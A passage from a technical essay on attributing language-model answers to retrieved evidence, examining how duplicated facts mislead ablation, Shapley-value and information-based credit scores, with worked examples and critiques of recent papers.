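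The same leaks explain much of the survival under the full mask. For most of Qwen2.5-VL's nine survivors, the value was still visible in a logo, chart or picture, or a long title was repeated elsewhere. Masking every annotated copy can therefore leave other copies readable, and this probably becomes more of a problem as models get better at reading small details. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest survival rate, and memory explains only a small part of that, since it could answer just 4 of its 32 questions with no document.

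The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose the questions instead of drawing them at random. About half of the inputs came from their stratified test sample, and on those alone the effect was 40–55%. This eases the concern about selection, but 10 to 14 answers per model are too few for a precise estimate. The effect is clearly present in all four models, but its exact size is uncertain.

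As a rough calculation, suppose between a fifth and a third of a dataset's questions have a copy, a keyword search returns both the copy and the gold page for half of those questions, and single-item ablation then misses the dependence for half of the correct answers. The labels would mislead for about 5–8% of correct answers. If ablation also missed half in MMDocRAG's candidate lists, where 52% of questions have a duplicated fact, the share would be about a quarter. No one has measured that second figure, but it suggests that how a dataset's evidence is collected matters at least as much as the documents.

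### The four-cell test

Masking the gold region and then everything leaves out one condition, in which the mask covers only the copies. Adding it gives a test for any two items, or two groups of items. Hold the rest of the input fixed and run the model with both, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Then combine the four values into an *interaction*:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

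The plant example produces all the main patterns. Chart A and sentence B each state the annual total, C and D give the half-year figures, and N is about the canteen.

| Both | First only | Second only | Neither | I | Meaning | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Substitutes: either item is enough | A and B, with C and D removed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Joint need: the answer takes both | C and D, with A and B removed |
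| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Single source: only the first item matters | A and N, with the rest removed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Memory or leakage: neither item is needed | A and B, with C and D left in |

The first and last rows both involve the chart and the sentence, which are substitutes when the half-year figures are removed. When those figures are present, the model still gives the total with both the chart and the sentence missing, and the result looks just like an answer from memory. A fifth run with no evidence helps to distinguish an answer from memory from one based on something else in the input. For the plant, the result of this run is 0, so the answer must have come from elsewhere in the input. A result of 1 would show that the model can answer from memory, but not that it did so when it had the documents.

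The value of I cannot replace the four cells, because different patterns can give the same value. I is 0 both for a single source and for an answer that needs neither item. It can also be the same for joint need and interference. In the variation where the input holds the chart, the sentence and an outdated page with the wrong total, we can test the chart against the outdated page while keeping the sentence. The model is right with both, right with only the chart, wrong with only the outdated page, and right with neither. That gives I = 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as for the two half-year figures, although here the outdated page is harmful.

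Names and signs also vary between fields. In decision theory, *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls two criteria *complementary* when an option must satisfy both to be satisfactory, and gives that case a positive interaction. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, draw the same distinction by adding features to a model in random order. If two features are redundant, only the first one added improves the predictions much, whereas features that the model needs jointly improve them only once both are present. But their score runs from −1 for joint need to +1 for redundancy, the opposite of the sign used here.

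*DuSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on both a conversation and a set of documents, applies the same calculation to improvements instead of removals. It replaces the retrieved conversation turns, the retrieved document passages, or both with the correct ones. Across 1,000 tasks, the estimated interaction was positive for identifying the right type of response and for attributing it to the right sources. Correcting one kind of evidence helped more when the other was also correct, as one would expect when a task needs both.

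In the masking experiment, the text model has a value for all four cells. Its accuracy is 100% with everything visible (because only correct answers count), 76% with the gold region masked, 76% with only the copies masked, and 20% with both masked. The average interaction is 1 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0.20 = −0.32, so substitution predominates. The averages also bound the number of questions that show the full pattern of substitutes. Of 25 answers, 19 stayed correct under each partial mask, so at least 13 stayed correct under both. At most 5 of those also stayed correct under the full mask, so at least 8 questions show the full pattern. The table above gives a maximum of 14.

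Six of the 25 answers failed when only the gold region was masked, even though the input still contained a strict copy. A copy can therefore state a fact without being enough for a particular model to answer correctly.

### When copies are not interchangeable

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They tested four models on 1,900 questions about invented events, so that memory could not help, and the models answered only 2–4% correctly without documents. Each document they supplied had been enough for a stronger model, GPT-4o, to answer the question.

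With one such document, the four models answered 53–73% of questions correctly. Adding more identical copies or paraphrases, for a total of five, made almost no difference. But five independently written documents, one each from news, social media, corporate, encyclopedia and blog sources, raised accuracy to 77–88%.

Much of the gain that Ross and colleagues attribute to diversity itself may come from the better chance of including one document that the model can use, since some documents are easier to read than others. When the single document was an encyclopedia entry, accuracy was 70–85%, compared with 37–62% for a social media post. A set with all five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry. For the largest model, that entry alone gave 82%, slightly more than the 80% for all five documents, though the two figures come from different samples of questions.

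On that explanation, removing the encyclopedia entry could stop the model from answering correctly, while removing any of the others would change nothing. Ablation would then label the entry as the only source, even though all five documents state the fact. That label would be right about the model, but anyone who read it as a description of the documents would wrongly conclude that the other four lacked the answer.

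Graded scores complicate this further, because real models rarely produce clean zeros and ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes an experiment that planted invented words in the Portuguese training data of a model that classifies what a user wants. One word determined a category by itself, either of two words determined a second category, and a third category required two words together. The model learned all three rules with at least 96.8% accuracy. Yet where both words were supposed to be required, each word alone still moved the log-odds of the category by a median of 2.4, compared with a joint effect of about 17. Only the redundant pair kept its planted structure. A dataset builder who plants evidence in a known pattern therefore still has to measure what pattern the model learned.

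### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) test a retrieved passage by removing it, replacing it with a related passage that does not support the answer, or adding a second copy of it. In their main experiment, they gave Qwen-3 8B the top five passages for each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Where possible, they targeted a passage that the model had reported using and that the benchmark also marked as support.

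| Model and dataset | Questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 200 | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 100 | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 100 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

These accuracies amount to a four-cell test of an exact copy, although Jain and Vedam do not present them that way. In the first row, accuracy is 58.5% when the input has two copies of the passage. Removing one copy restores the original input, apart from the passage's position, and accuracy stays at 58.5%. Removing both lowers it to 28.5%. Removing a copy therefore lowers accuracy by 30 points when it is the only one, but has no effect when there is a second. The passage's text and the question are the same in both cases, so the duplicate alone changes the passage's ablation label from "used" to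 "unused".

The duplicate's position could matter. Jain and Vedam tested this on 60 questions by placing the duplicate at the front, next to the original, or at the end. Correctness changed for at most 6.7% of questions, so position probably has a small effect here.

A larger complication is that the model may answer from memory. In a separate run with no passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 58% when it had them. Up to 38% of its correct answers with the passages could therefore be ones it would have given without them. For those questions, removing a passage would not change the answer, even if the passage had no copy.

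Jain and Vedam argue that a duplicate is not entirely neutral, because it can change how the model says it used its evidence. They measure this with a *trace divergence*, which gives a weight of 0.5 to changes in the set of passages the model lists as used, 0.3 to a change of answer, and 0.2 to the change in its stated confidence. The divergence averaged 0.632 after a removal and 0.074 after a duplication.

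The value for removals is large partly because of how divergence is calculated. If the model originally listed the target and one other passage, and afterwards lists only the other, half of the combined set has changed. That alone makes the divergence 0.25, even if the answer and confidence stay the same. The small value for duplicates is more informative because no passage was removed. For Qwen-3 8B, duplication also slightly raised the share of listed passages that matched the benchmark's support (p = 0.039), but it did not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.945). A copy may therefore change which passage a model lists, but the effect looks small and the evidence is mixed.

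### Two supporting passages

Jain and Vedam also took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had returned at least two supporting passages, and removed the first passage alone, the second alone, and then both. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. The average F1 fell by 0.205 without the first passage, 0.186 without the second, and 0.493 without both.

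In 7 of the 51 cases (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. Jain and Vedam call this a "strong complementary" pattern and say that single removals may understate dependence on evidence when passages are "jointly necessary".

This pattern means the two passages are substitutes. Either could be removed without breaking the answer as long as the other stayed, which is the first row of the four-cell table. If the answer had needed both, removing either one would have broken it, and single-item ablation would have detected both. The confusion probably comes from looking at the removals instead of the passages. Because the passages can replace each other, the removals reinforce each other, and the second does much more harm after the first than it would alone.

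On average, too, the two supporting passages acted more as substitutes than as complements, even though the benchmark was designed to require both. If d₁ and d₂ are the average drops from removing each passage alone, and d₁₂ is the average drop from removing both, the interaction is I = d₁ + d₂ − d₁₂ = 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.102. It is negative because removing both passages caused a larger drop than the two separate drops added together.

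The averages that Jain and Vedam report are consistent only if removing a passage sometimes *improved* the answer, a condition they do not mention. They define synergy as the joint drop minus the larger of the two single drops, and report an average of 0.046. Since the joint drop averages 0.493, the larger single drop must average 0.493 − 0.046 = 0.447. The two single drops add up to only 0.391 on average, so the smaller one must average 0.391 − 0.447 = −0.056, where a negative drop means the answer improved.

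Over 51 questions, that is a total gain of about 2.9 points of F1. No single question can gain more than 1, so at least three must have gained. This is plausible, since the model often started with a wrong answer and a passage can mislead as well as help. The averages therefore mix substitution with interference, and separating them would require the four scores for each question.

Passages can substitute for each other without being copies. In one of the seven questions, which asked for a book series, the supporting passages were articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model answered correctly with either article removed, but named a different series with both removed. Although the articles have different subjects, each was apparently enough in combination with the three remaining passages or with what the model already knew.

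*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) treats a related result as a sign of a shortcut. It withholds each of two supporting facts in turn and checks whether a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the right result. If so, it calls the model's approach *disconnected reasoning*, because the model never had to use one fact to find or interpret the other. A model can therefore answer a question that is supposed to need two facts when either piece of evidence is removed, because the evidence is redundant or because the model has bypassed one of the steps. The four cells look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires reading the passages to see whether each one states the needed fact.

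## How should credit be divided among copies?

The four-cell test compares two items, or two groups of items, at a time. When the input has ten passages, researchers usually want a score for how much each one contributed to the answer. The two most common formulas for this use only the values v(S).

The leave-one-out score is single-item ablation written as a number. If D is the full set of items, the score of item i is

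LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D \ {i}).

In the plant example this is 1 − 1 = 0 for all five items.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, takes smaller sets into account too. Suppose the items enter an empty input one at a time, in random order. An item's Shapley value is the average amount by which v rises when that item enters. With n items, and S standing for the set that entered before i,

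φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

In the plant example, the canteen paragraph N never changes v, so it gets 0 and we can ignore it. The other four items, the chart A, the sentence B and the half-year figures C and D, can be ordered in 24 ways. In each order, one item raises v from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order.

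- A does so in the 6 orders where it comes first, and in the 4 orders where it comes second, after C or D. If A comes third or fourth, the items before it already include B or both half-year figures. That makes 10 orders out of 24, or 5/12, and B gets the same.
- C does so only when D comes first and C second. That makes 2 orders out of 24, or 1/12, and D gets the same.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a shorter route. Write v as a polynomial in which each letter is 1 if the item is present and 0 if not:

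v = A + B + CD − AB − ACD − BCD + ABCD.

We then split each coefficient equally among the letters in its term. A gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 5/12, and C gets 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total value, items that play the same role get the same credit, items that never change v get nothing, and the credits for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate credits. The second condition gives A and B equal shares even if the model read only the chart. An equal split therefore follows from the rule and is not evidence of which copy the model read.

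It does matter which scores are zero. If v is monotone, an item's Shapley value is positive exactly when the item belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here A, B, C and D have positive values and N has a value of zero, which matches the result of the NESS test.

### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *degree of responsibility*, from 2004, gives a redundant cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that one vote decided the result.

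In the plant example, the chart becomes decisive once the sentence and one half-year figure are removed, so k = 2 and its responsibility is 1/3. A half-year figure becomes decisive once the chart and the sentence are removed, so its responsibility is also 1/3.

| Item | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chart) | 0 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| B (sentence) | 0 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
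| C (first half-year) | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| D (second half-year) | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| N (canteen) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The responsibilities add up to 4/3, so they are not shares of a whole. If v is monotone, an item's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal breaking set that contains it. A score of 1/3 therefore means that an experimenter must remove the item and two others together before its removal makes a difference. The Shapley value instead measures how often an item would be the one to complete the answer. The chart gets five times as much as a half-year figure because, unlike the figure, it can complete the answer alone.

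### What repetition does to the shares

Shapley credit depends heavily on how many times a fact appears in the input. Suppose k passages contain the same fact, one other passage supports the answer in a different way, and any one of these k + 1 passages is enough. In each ordering, the first of these passages to be added gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, each gets 1/(k + 1), so the copies together get k/(k + 1).

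Now suppose the answer needs two facts. Again k passages state the first fact, but only one passage states the second. That passage completes the answer unless it enters before all the copies, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orders. It therefore gets k/(k + 1) of the credit, and the copies share the remaining 1/(k + 1).

| Number of copies, k | Copies' total share if either source is enough | Copies' total share if the answer needs both facts |
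|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

So repeating a fact raises its total credit in one case and lowers it in the other. A finding that a model "relied mostly on the annual report" may only reflect how many pages of the report the search returned. Responsibility is less sensitive to repetition. When the answer needs both facts, the only passage stating one of them has a responsibility of 1, however many copies of the other fact there are.

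This matters for proposals to pay authors according to Shapley values, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) suggest in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*. They argue that the method penalizes redundancy, because each of many similar documents adds little, and so encourages authors to write something new. Each redundant document does get less credit, but an author can sometimes gain by adding copies. An author with one of two interchangeable documents gets half the credit, and could raise that to nine tenths by posting eight more copies. The penalty works as intended when the copies belong to different authors, or when the answer also needs someone else's fact.

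### Equal credit for opposite relationships

With k = 1, both columns of the table give 1/2, so two passages that can replace each other get the same Shapley values as two passages that the answer needs together, although single-item ablation gives opposite labels in the two cases. The interaction I from the four-cell test differs between them. It is −1 for the substitutes and +1 for the jointly needed pair.

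For larger inputs, the *Shapley interaction index* averages this quantity over the other items that might be present:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j. In the plant example, the index is −2/3 for the chart and the sentence, +1/3 for the two half-year figures, and −1/6 for the chart with either half-year figure. The first value is not −1 because the chart and the sentence stop mattering once both half-year figures are present.

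An experimenter who already has v for every subset can compute the index without running the model again. The index is arguably more useful than the credits for labeling evidence, because its signs show that A and B are alternatives and that C and D are partners.

### Shapley values on retrieved documents

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compared several credit rules on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of search queries, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Each question came with ten documents, of which five were relevant, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. They defined v(S) as the log-probability of the model's original response when it saw only the documents in S, so exact Shapley values required evaluating all 1,024 subsets.

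The main test was whether a rule could find the documents that mattered most *together*. For each k from 2 to 5, an exhaustive search found the k documents that lowered v the most when removed together. Nematov and colleagues then took the k documents with the highest scores under each rule and measured what fraction belonged to that set. The ranges below cover three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. The chance column shows k/10, the average fraction of the set that k documents picked at random from ten would match.

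| k | Chance | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley | ContextCite, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.74–0.77 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.73–0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.73–0.77 |

Leave-one-out does much worse than the Shapley value throughout, and at k = 5 it is only about 0.1 better than chance. Saving computation is not a strong reason to use it either, because ContextCite, a 2024 tool, matched exact Shapley values with about a tenth of the runs. ContextCite removes random selections of items, fits a linear model that predicts v from which items were present, and uses each item's weight as its score.

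Even exact Shapley values missed a fifth to nearly a third of the most damaging documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents, which is plausible because a ranking of single items can't represent sets. Suppose an answer needs two facts, P and Q, and the input has two copies of each. All four items get a Shapley value of 1/4. Removing both copies of P or both copies of Q breaks the answer, but removing one copy of each does not, and equal scores can't distinguish the damaging pairs from the harmless ones.

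They also suggest that Shapley's conditions generally fail for these models because the log-probability is not additive across documents. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The additivity condition concerns adding two value functions, such as those for two queries, and doesn't require the documents' effects to add up within a single function. The Shapley value is well defined for any value function v.

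A second experiment used invented facts, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each input had two useful documents followed by eight useless ones. The useful documents were related in one of three ways, with 20 cases of each. Nematov and colleagues ran each case twice, swapping the order of the two useful documents.

When the two documents were near-duplicates, the first one got more credit. The printed example asks about the traditional greeting in Blimpton, and the model's answer follows the wording of whichever document came first. Since v here is the log-probability of that exact response, a document with the same wording will score higher than a paraphrase. The gap may therefore reflect the match in wording as well as any preference for the first position. An experimenter interested in the fact could reduce this problem by scoring only the tokens that state it.

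When the answer needed one document to interpret the other, all the methods gave most of the credit to the document that contained the final answer. In one question, about the salary of a planet's most popular actor, document A named the actor and document B gave her salary. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue A. But if each document were useless alone, as Nematov and colleagues intended, the Shapley value would have to give both the same credit. The unequal scores mean that v was not the same for A and B. B contains the actor's name, the salary and a remark that she is among the highest earners, so B alone probably makes the response fairly likely.

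They report that the utility values cannot distinguish complementary documents, which each supply half of an answer, from duplicates. That is true of scores for single documents, but the values for pairs can distinguish them, as the interaction index does. Their printed example is also a poor test. Asked which two functions a magical loom performs, the model replied only that the loom "performs two functions", which it could have said without either document.

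### Credit scores when a copy is present

Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the long-document questions from their masking experiment, using the text model and 128 random ablations per input. The best-ranked gold block had an average rank of 2.7 on the control questions, where the fact had no known copy, and 13.0 on questions with a copy in the input. The two groups contain different questions, so differences other than the presence of a copy could contribute to the gap. The block rankings were also only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations.

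Two further results are consistent with copies sharing the credit. When a copy was present, the gold block received about a third of its score on a control, and all instances of the fact together received about as much as a lone gold block.

An idealized version of ContextCite shows how this happens. Suppose v is 0 or 1, each ablation keeps each item with probability 1/2, and the linear fit is exact. An item's weight is then the probability that including it changes v. With k interchangeable copies, a copy changes v only when the other k − 1 are all missing, so its weight is 1/2^(k−1). A lone source gets 1, each of two copies gets 1/2, and each of three gets 1/4. A weight of 1/3 falls between the values for two and three copies. Unlike Shapley values, these weights don't always add up to 1. With four copies, they total 1/2.

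A low score could therefore mean that a document is useless or that other documents contain the same information. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, don't distinguish between these cases. They use approximate Shapley values to compare what the retrieval stage ranks highly with what the generator uses. If the top-ranked document falls outside the generator's top few, they call it "wasted retrieval" and interpret it as a document that the generator largely ignored. For the top three places, the rate of wasted retrieval ranged from 16% to 77.5%, depending on the dataset and models.

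Some of those documents may have had copies, since Randl and colleagues note that retrieved documents often overlap. If five documents state the same fact, small differences in wording or position determine which three rank highest. Their alignment measure has a related problem. It counts a document as relevant to the answer only if its share of the credit exceeds 1.5 divided by the number of documents, or 15% for ten. If seven equally good copies split the credit, each would get 14% and none would count as relevant.

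### Cloned agents

The same arithmetic applies to language-model agents that work on a task together. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu consider three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them is enough to earn the full score, so leave-one-out gives each agent 14 − 14 = 0, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3.

They also tested a three-agent system on 50 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical answers against a list of criteria. Without clones, the leave-one-out ranking of the agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.575 with the exact Shapley ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they gave each agent an identical clone, the correlation fell to 0. Their table for the clone test also lists other methods, but the figures for those methods are identical to the ones from the experiment without clones, so the table gives little evidence of how they handle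 redundancy.

Their own method, SLIC, avoids reruns by having a language model read the record of a single run and identify which statements support which. SLIC uses these links to derive a logical formula for the sets of agents that would have been enough, then computes Shapley values from the formula. Its correlation with the exact ranking was 0.814, and it used about a seventh as many model calls.

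The method is weakest at finding the alternative copies. In one case, a criterion worth 7 points required stating that a patient's ulcers might indicate cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease. Agents A and B both named the disease, but the method recorded only A because B stated the diagnosis as certain rather than possible. It gave A all 7 points, when each agent should have received 3.5.

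Jiang, Zhu and Zhu checked 160 of the recovered support links by deleting the supporting content, including every repeated mention of it, and rerunning the agent that had relied on it. They confirmed 149, which is good evidence that the links in the formula are mostly real. As they acknowledge, though, the check doesn't measure how many links are missing. For overdetermined answers, a missing link is the more serious error, because it makes one of two alternative sources look like the only one.

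### Grouping copies before dividing the credit

If credit varies with the number of copies, an obvious remedy is to treat all the copies as one item. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley method does this, although its purpose is to save computation. It represents each document as a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors, and groups documents whose vectors all lie within a chosen distance ε of each other. It then computes a Shapley value for each group and splits it equally among the group's members.

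If A and B form a group G in the plant example, the polynomial becomes v = G + CD − GCD. The group gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so the chart and the sentence (A and B) get 1/3 each instead of 5/12. The half-year figures (C and D) get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each instead of 1/12.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan would count these differences of 1/12 as approximation error, because their benchmark is the exact Shapley value for single documents. For comparing evidence, though, the grouped values seem better, because a group's share depends on what its fact contributes to the answer, not on how many documents repeat it. With five copies of the annual total, the ungrouped method would give the half-year figures a combined share of only 1/21, while the grouped method would still give them 1/3.

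Their test used Amazon reviews. For each of 48 queries about products, GPT-4o summarized the eight most relevant reviews, and v was the average of GPT-4o's own four ratings of the summary's coverage. For one query about the quality of a game controller, two reviews praised the low price but were vague about quality. The exact Shapley values of these two reviews were 0.59 and 0.53, and the grouped method gave each 0.58. Over all queries, the average error was 12% when the method evaluated 60% as many subsets as the exact calculation, and 26% when it evaluated 2% as many.

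These results support grouping as a way to save money when the documents are short and in one medium. They don't show that the members of a group are copies in the strict sense, and similarity is an unreliable guide to that. A sentence giving the plant's output as 48,000 tonnes and an outdated one giving 45,000 are nearly identical, but only one supports the answer. A chart and a sentence may state the same fact but look different, and such copies are common in long PDFs. A dataset that groups evidence before dividing credit therefore needs a check that each member of a group states the required fact on its own.

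### Scoring only unique information

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view, that repetition should earn no credit. They worry that if an explanation credits every copy, one claim repeated five times looks like five independent sources. An attacker could exploit this by planting a malicious instruction in several retrieved documents.

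Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with a traveler looking for a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, and C says to turn right. The traveler turns left. They argue that a good explanation would mainly credit A and give almost no credit to B, who added no information, or C, whose advice the traveler didn't follow.

Their measure, RISE, starts from the *conditional mutual information* between an item and the model's output T:

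Δ(i) = I(i ; T | all other items).

An item's Δ is how much it reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows everything else in the input. RISE divides each Δ by the sum of Δ over all items plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The definition does not reproduce the result in the café story, and nothing in the formula favors the person who spoke first. A's advice adds nothing for someone who already knows B's, so Δ(A) = 0. Likewise, B's adds nothing for someone who already knows A's, so Δ(B) = 0. Sengupta and colleagues prove a corollary that two exact duplicates both get zero. C also gets zero, as they intend, so nobody gets any credit for the left turn.

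The corollary also contradicts their next result, that adding a redundant item leaves the scores of the existing items unchanged. If only A gives the correct direction in an input, A's score is positive. When an exact copy of A is added, A's score should stay the same according to that result, but drop to zero according to the corollary. The corollary follows from the definition, because the added copy is one of the "other items" on which A's score depends.

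RISE is therefore close to an information-theoretic version of leave-one-out, and has the same weakness. The experiments are consistent with this. In a GPT-2 test with overlapping passages, RISE and a leave-one-out baseline match to the last printed digit on both measures. Another test measured how far credit splits across duplicated text, with lower scores being better. RISE scored 0.50, a removal-based method 0.73, and attention weights 0.29. An appendix gives RISE 0.07 on what appears to be the same measure, so it's hard to know how far to trust any of these figures.

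The measure is also difficult to apply to a single answer, because mutual information describes how two things vary together and so requires a distribution of inputs and outputs. The chart doesn't vary within one fixed input, so an estimate has to use other prompts. The resulting score describes how the model tends to depend on a certain type of item, which may not match what happened in this case.

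The worry behind RISE is still reasonable, and the paper includes a version that handles it better. This version scores a group g of items as I(g ; T | all items outside g). If g contains both A and B, the score is positive, because someone who knows neither piece of advice can't predict the left turn. Scoring A and B together is the information-theoretic counterpart of removing every copy at once.

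The group's score can also be broken down by counting the copies one at a time. Whichever of A and B is counted first gets credit for everything the advice contributes, and the other gets none. So the formula can credit a single copy only after someone has decided which to count first.

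## Can any test show which source the model used?

Suppose the input holds only the chart and the sentence from the plant example, each giving the yearly total as 48,000 tonnes. A model could arrive at the answer in at least three ways:

- A *chart-first* model reads the chart, and turns to the sentence only if there is no chart.
- A *cross-checking* model reads both, and goes with the chart if they disagree.
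- A *pooling* model adds up the support for each figure across the whole input and reports the figure with the most.

All three answer correctly when given both copies, the chart alone or the sentence alone, and fail when given neither. So for each set S, v(S) is the same for all three, and so is everything calculated from it, including leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, the minimal sufficient sets and the interaction from the four-cell test. More deletions can't distinguish them, because these four sets are the only ones possible.

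A graded v might help a little, because the pooling model should be more confident with two copies than with one, while the chart-first model should not. But agreement between the copies would also make the cross-checking model more confident, so a rise in confidence would not distinguish the pooling model from the cross-checking model. And if one copy already makes a model nearly certain, adding the second may not visibly raise its confidence.

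### One cause acts while another stands by

The chart-first model resembles the fire that burned a house down shortly before a second fire arrived. This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces the effect while a backup that would also have been enough does nothing. *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, by Collins, begins with Suzy, who throws a rock and shatters a bottle. In the standard complication, Billy also throws a rock, but Suzy's arrives first. Her throw still broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

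Philosophers have found this hard to handle. David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best known of those that define causes by what would have happened without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how it treats pre-emption later led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a causal theory, so the line between overdetermination and pre-emption depends on the theory.

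*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) presents a programming language for such cases. In one example, neurons stand for a general, a major and a private. The general's neuron makes the private's fire, but if the general's had not fired, the major's would have made the private's fire instead. The paper also points out that two equivalent functions can have different causes. This is true of the three models above, which have the same v but use the evidence differently.

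The natural way to tell which cause produced an effect is to look at what happened between them. We know Suzy's rock broke the bottle because it hit the bottle and Billy's did not. For a language model, the corresponding events happen inside the model.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, run into the same limit when they define a faithful citation. One of their conditions is that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model must either make a different statement or reach the same one differently, for example from another document or from memory. If the statement stays the same, an observer can't tell whether the citation was unfaithful or the model used another source after the change. They conclude that testing this condition directly would take more insight into the model's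 internal decisions than current techniques provide, and leave it to future work.

### Memory as a copy that no one can delete

An experimenter can delete every copy of a fact from the documents but not from the model's memory, which acts as an extra copy that is always available.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created such a copy on purpose by training three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They compared attribution scores before and after this training. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts kept out of training. Four attribution tools, including ContextCite, ranked the passages by how much each contributed to the answer.

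The rankings from before and after training agreed only weakly. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the low end of that range is close to chance. The three tools that score a passage by its effect on the response's log-probability tended to give lower scores after training.

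Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure of the tools because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support, but a score meant to show which source the model used should fall when the model stops relying on the passage and answers from memory. The experiment can't show whether the tools became less accurate or the models changed what they relied on.

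They also adapted the tools to label each passage as contributing through the context or through memory. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. But the correct labels were based only on which collection each passage came from, and a model can still read a passage that it has seen in training. The adapted tools also attributed a relevant passage to memory if removing it barely affected the response, even though one of the other five passages could have supplied the information instead.

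### Replacing the value everywhere

Value substitution avoids the need to delete the model's memory by making the documents contradict it. Abbas and colleagues replace a value, usually a year, with a false one throughout the passages' titles and text, and check which of the two the model gives. They skip any question that contains the original value, because the model could read it there, and discard answers that give neither value.

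Because every copy changes at once, redundancy among the passages can't hide the answer's dependence on them. The method does not show which copy the model read, and it works only if the edit changes everything from which the model could get the original value. In the full plant example, changing 48,000 to 53,000 in the chart and the sentence would leave the half-year figures at 22,000 and 26,000. A model that added them would answer "48,000 tonnes", and the test would wrongly attribute the answer to memory.

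A leak of this kind affected the first version of the experiment, which edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title. Depending on the setting, the true value was still visible in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the claims first labeled as coming from memory. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

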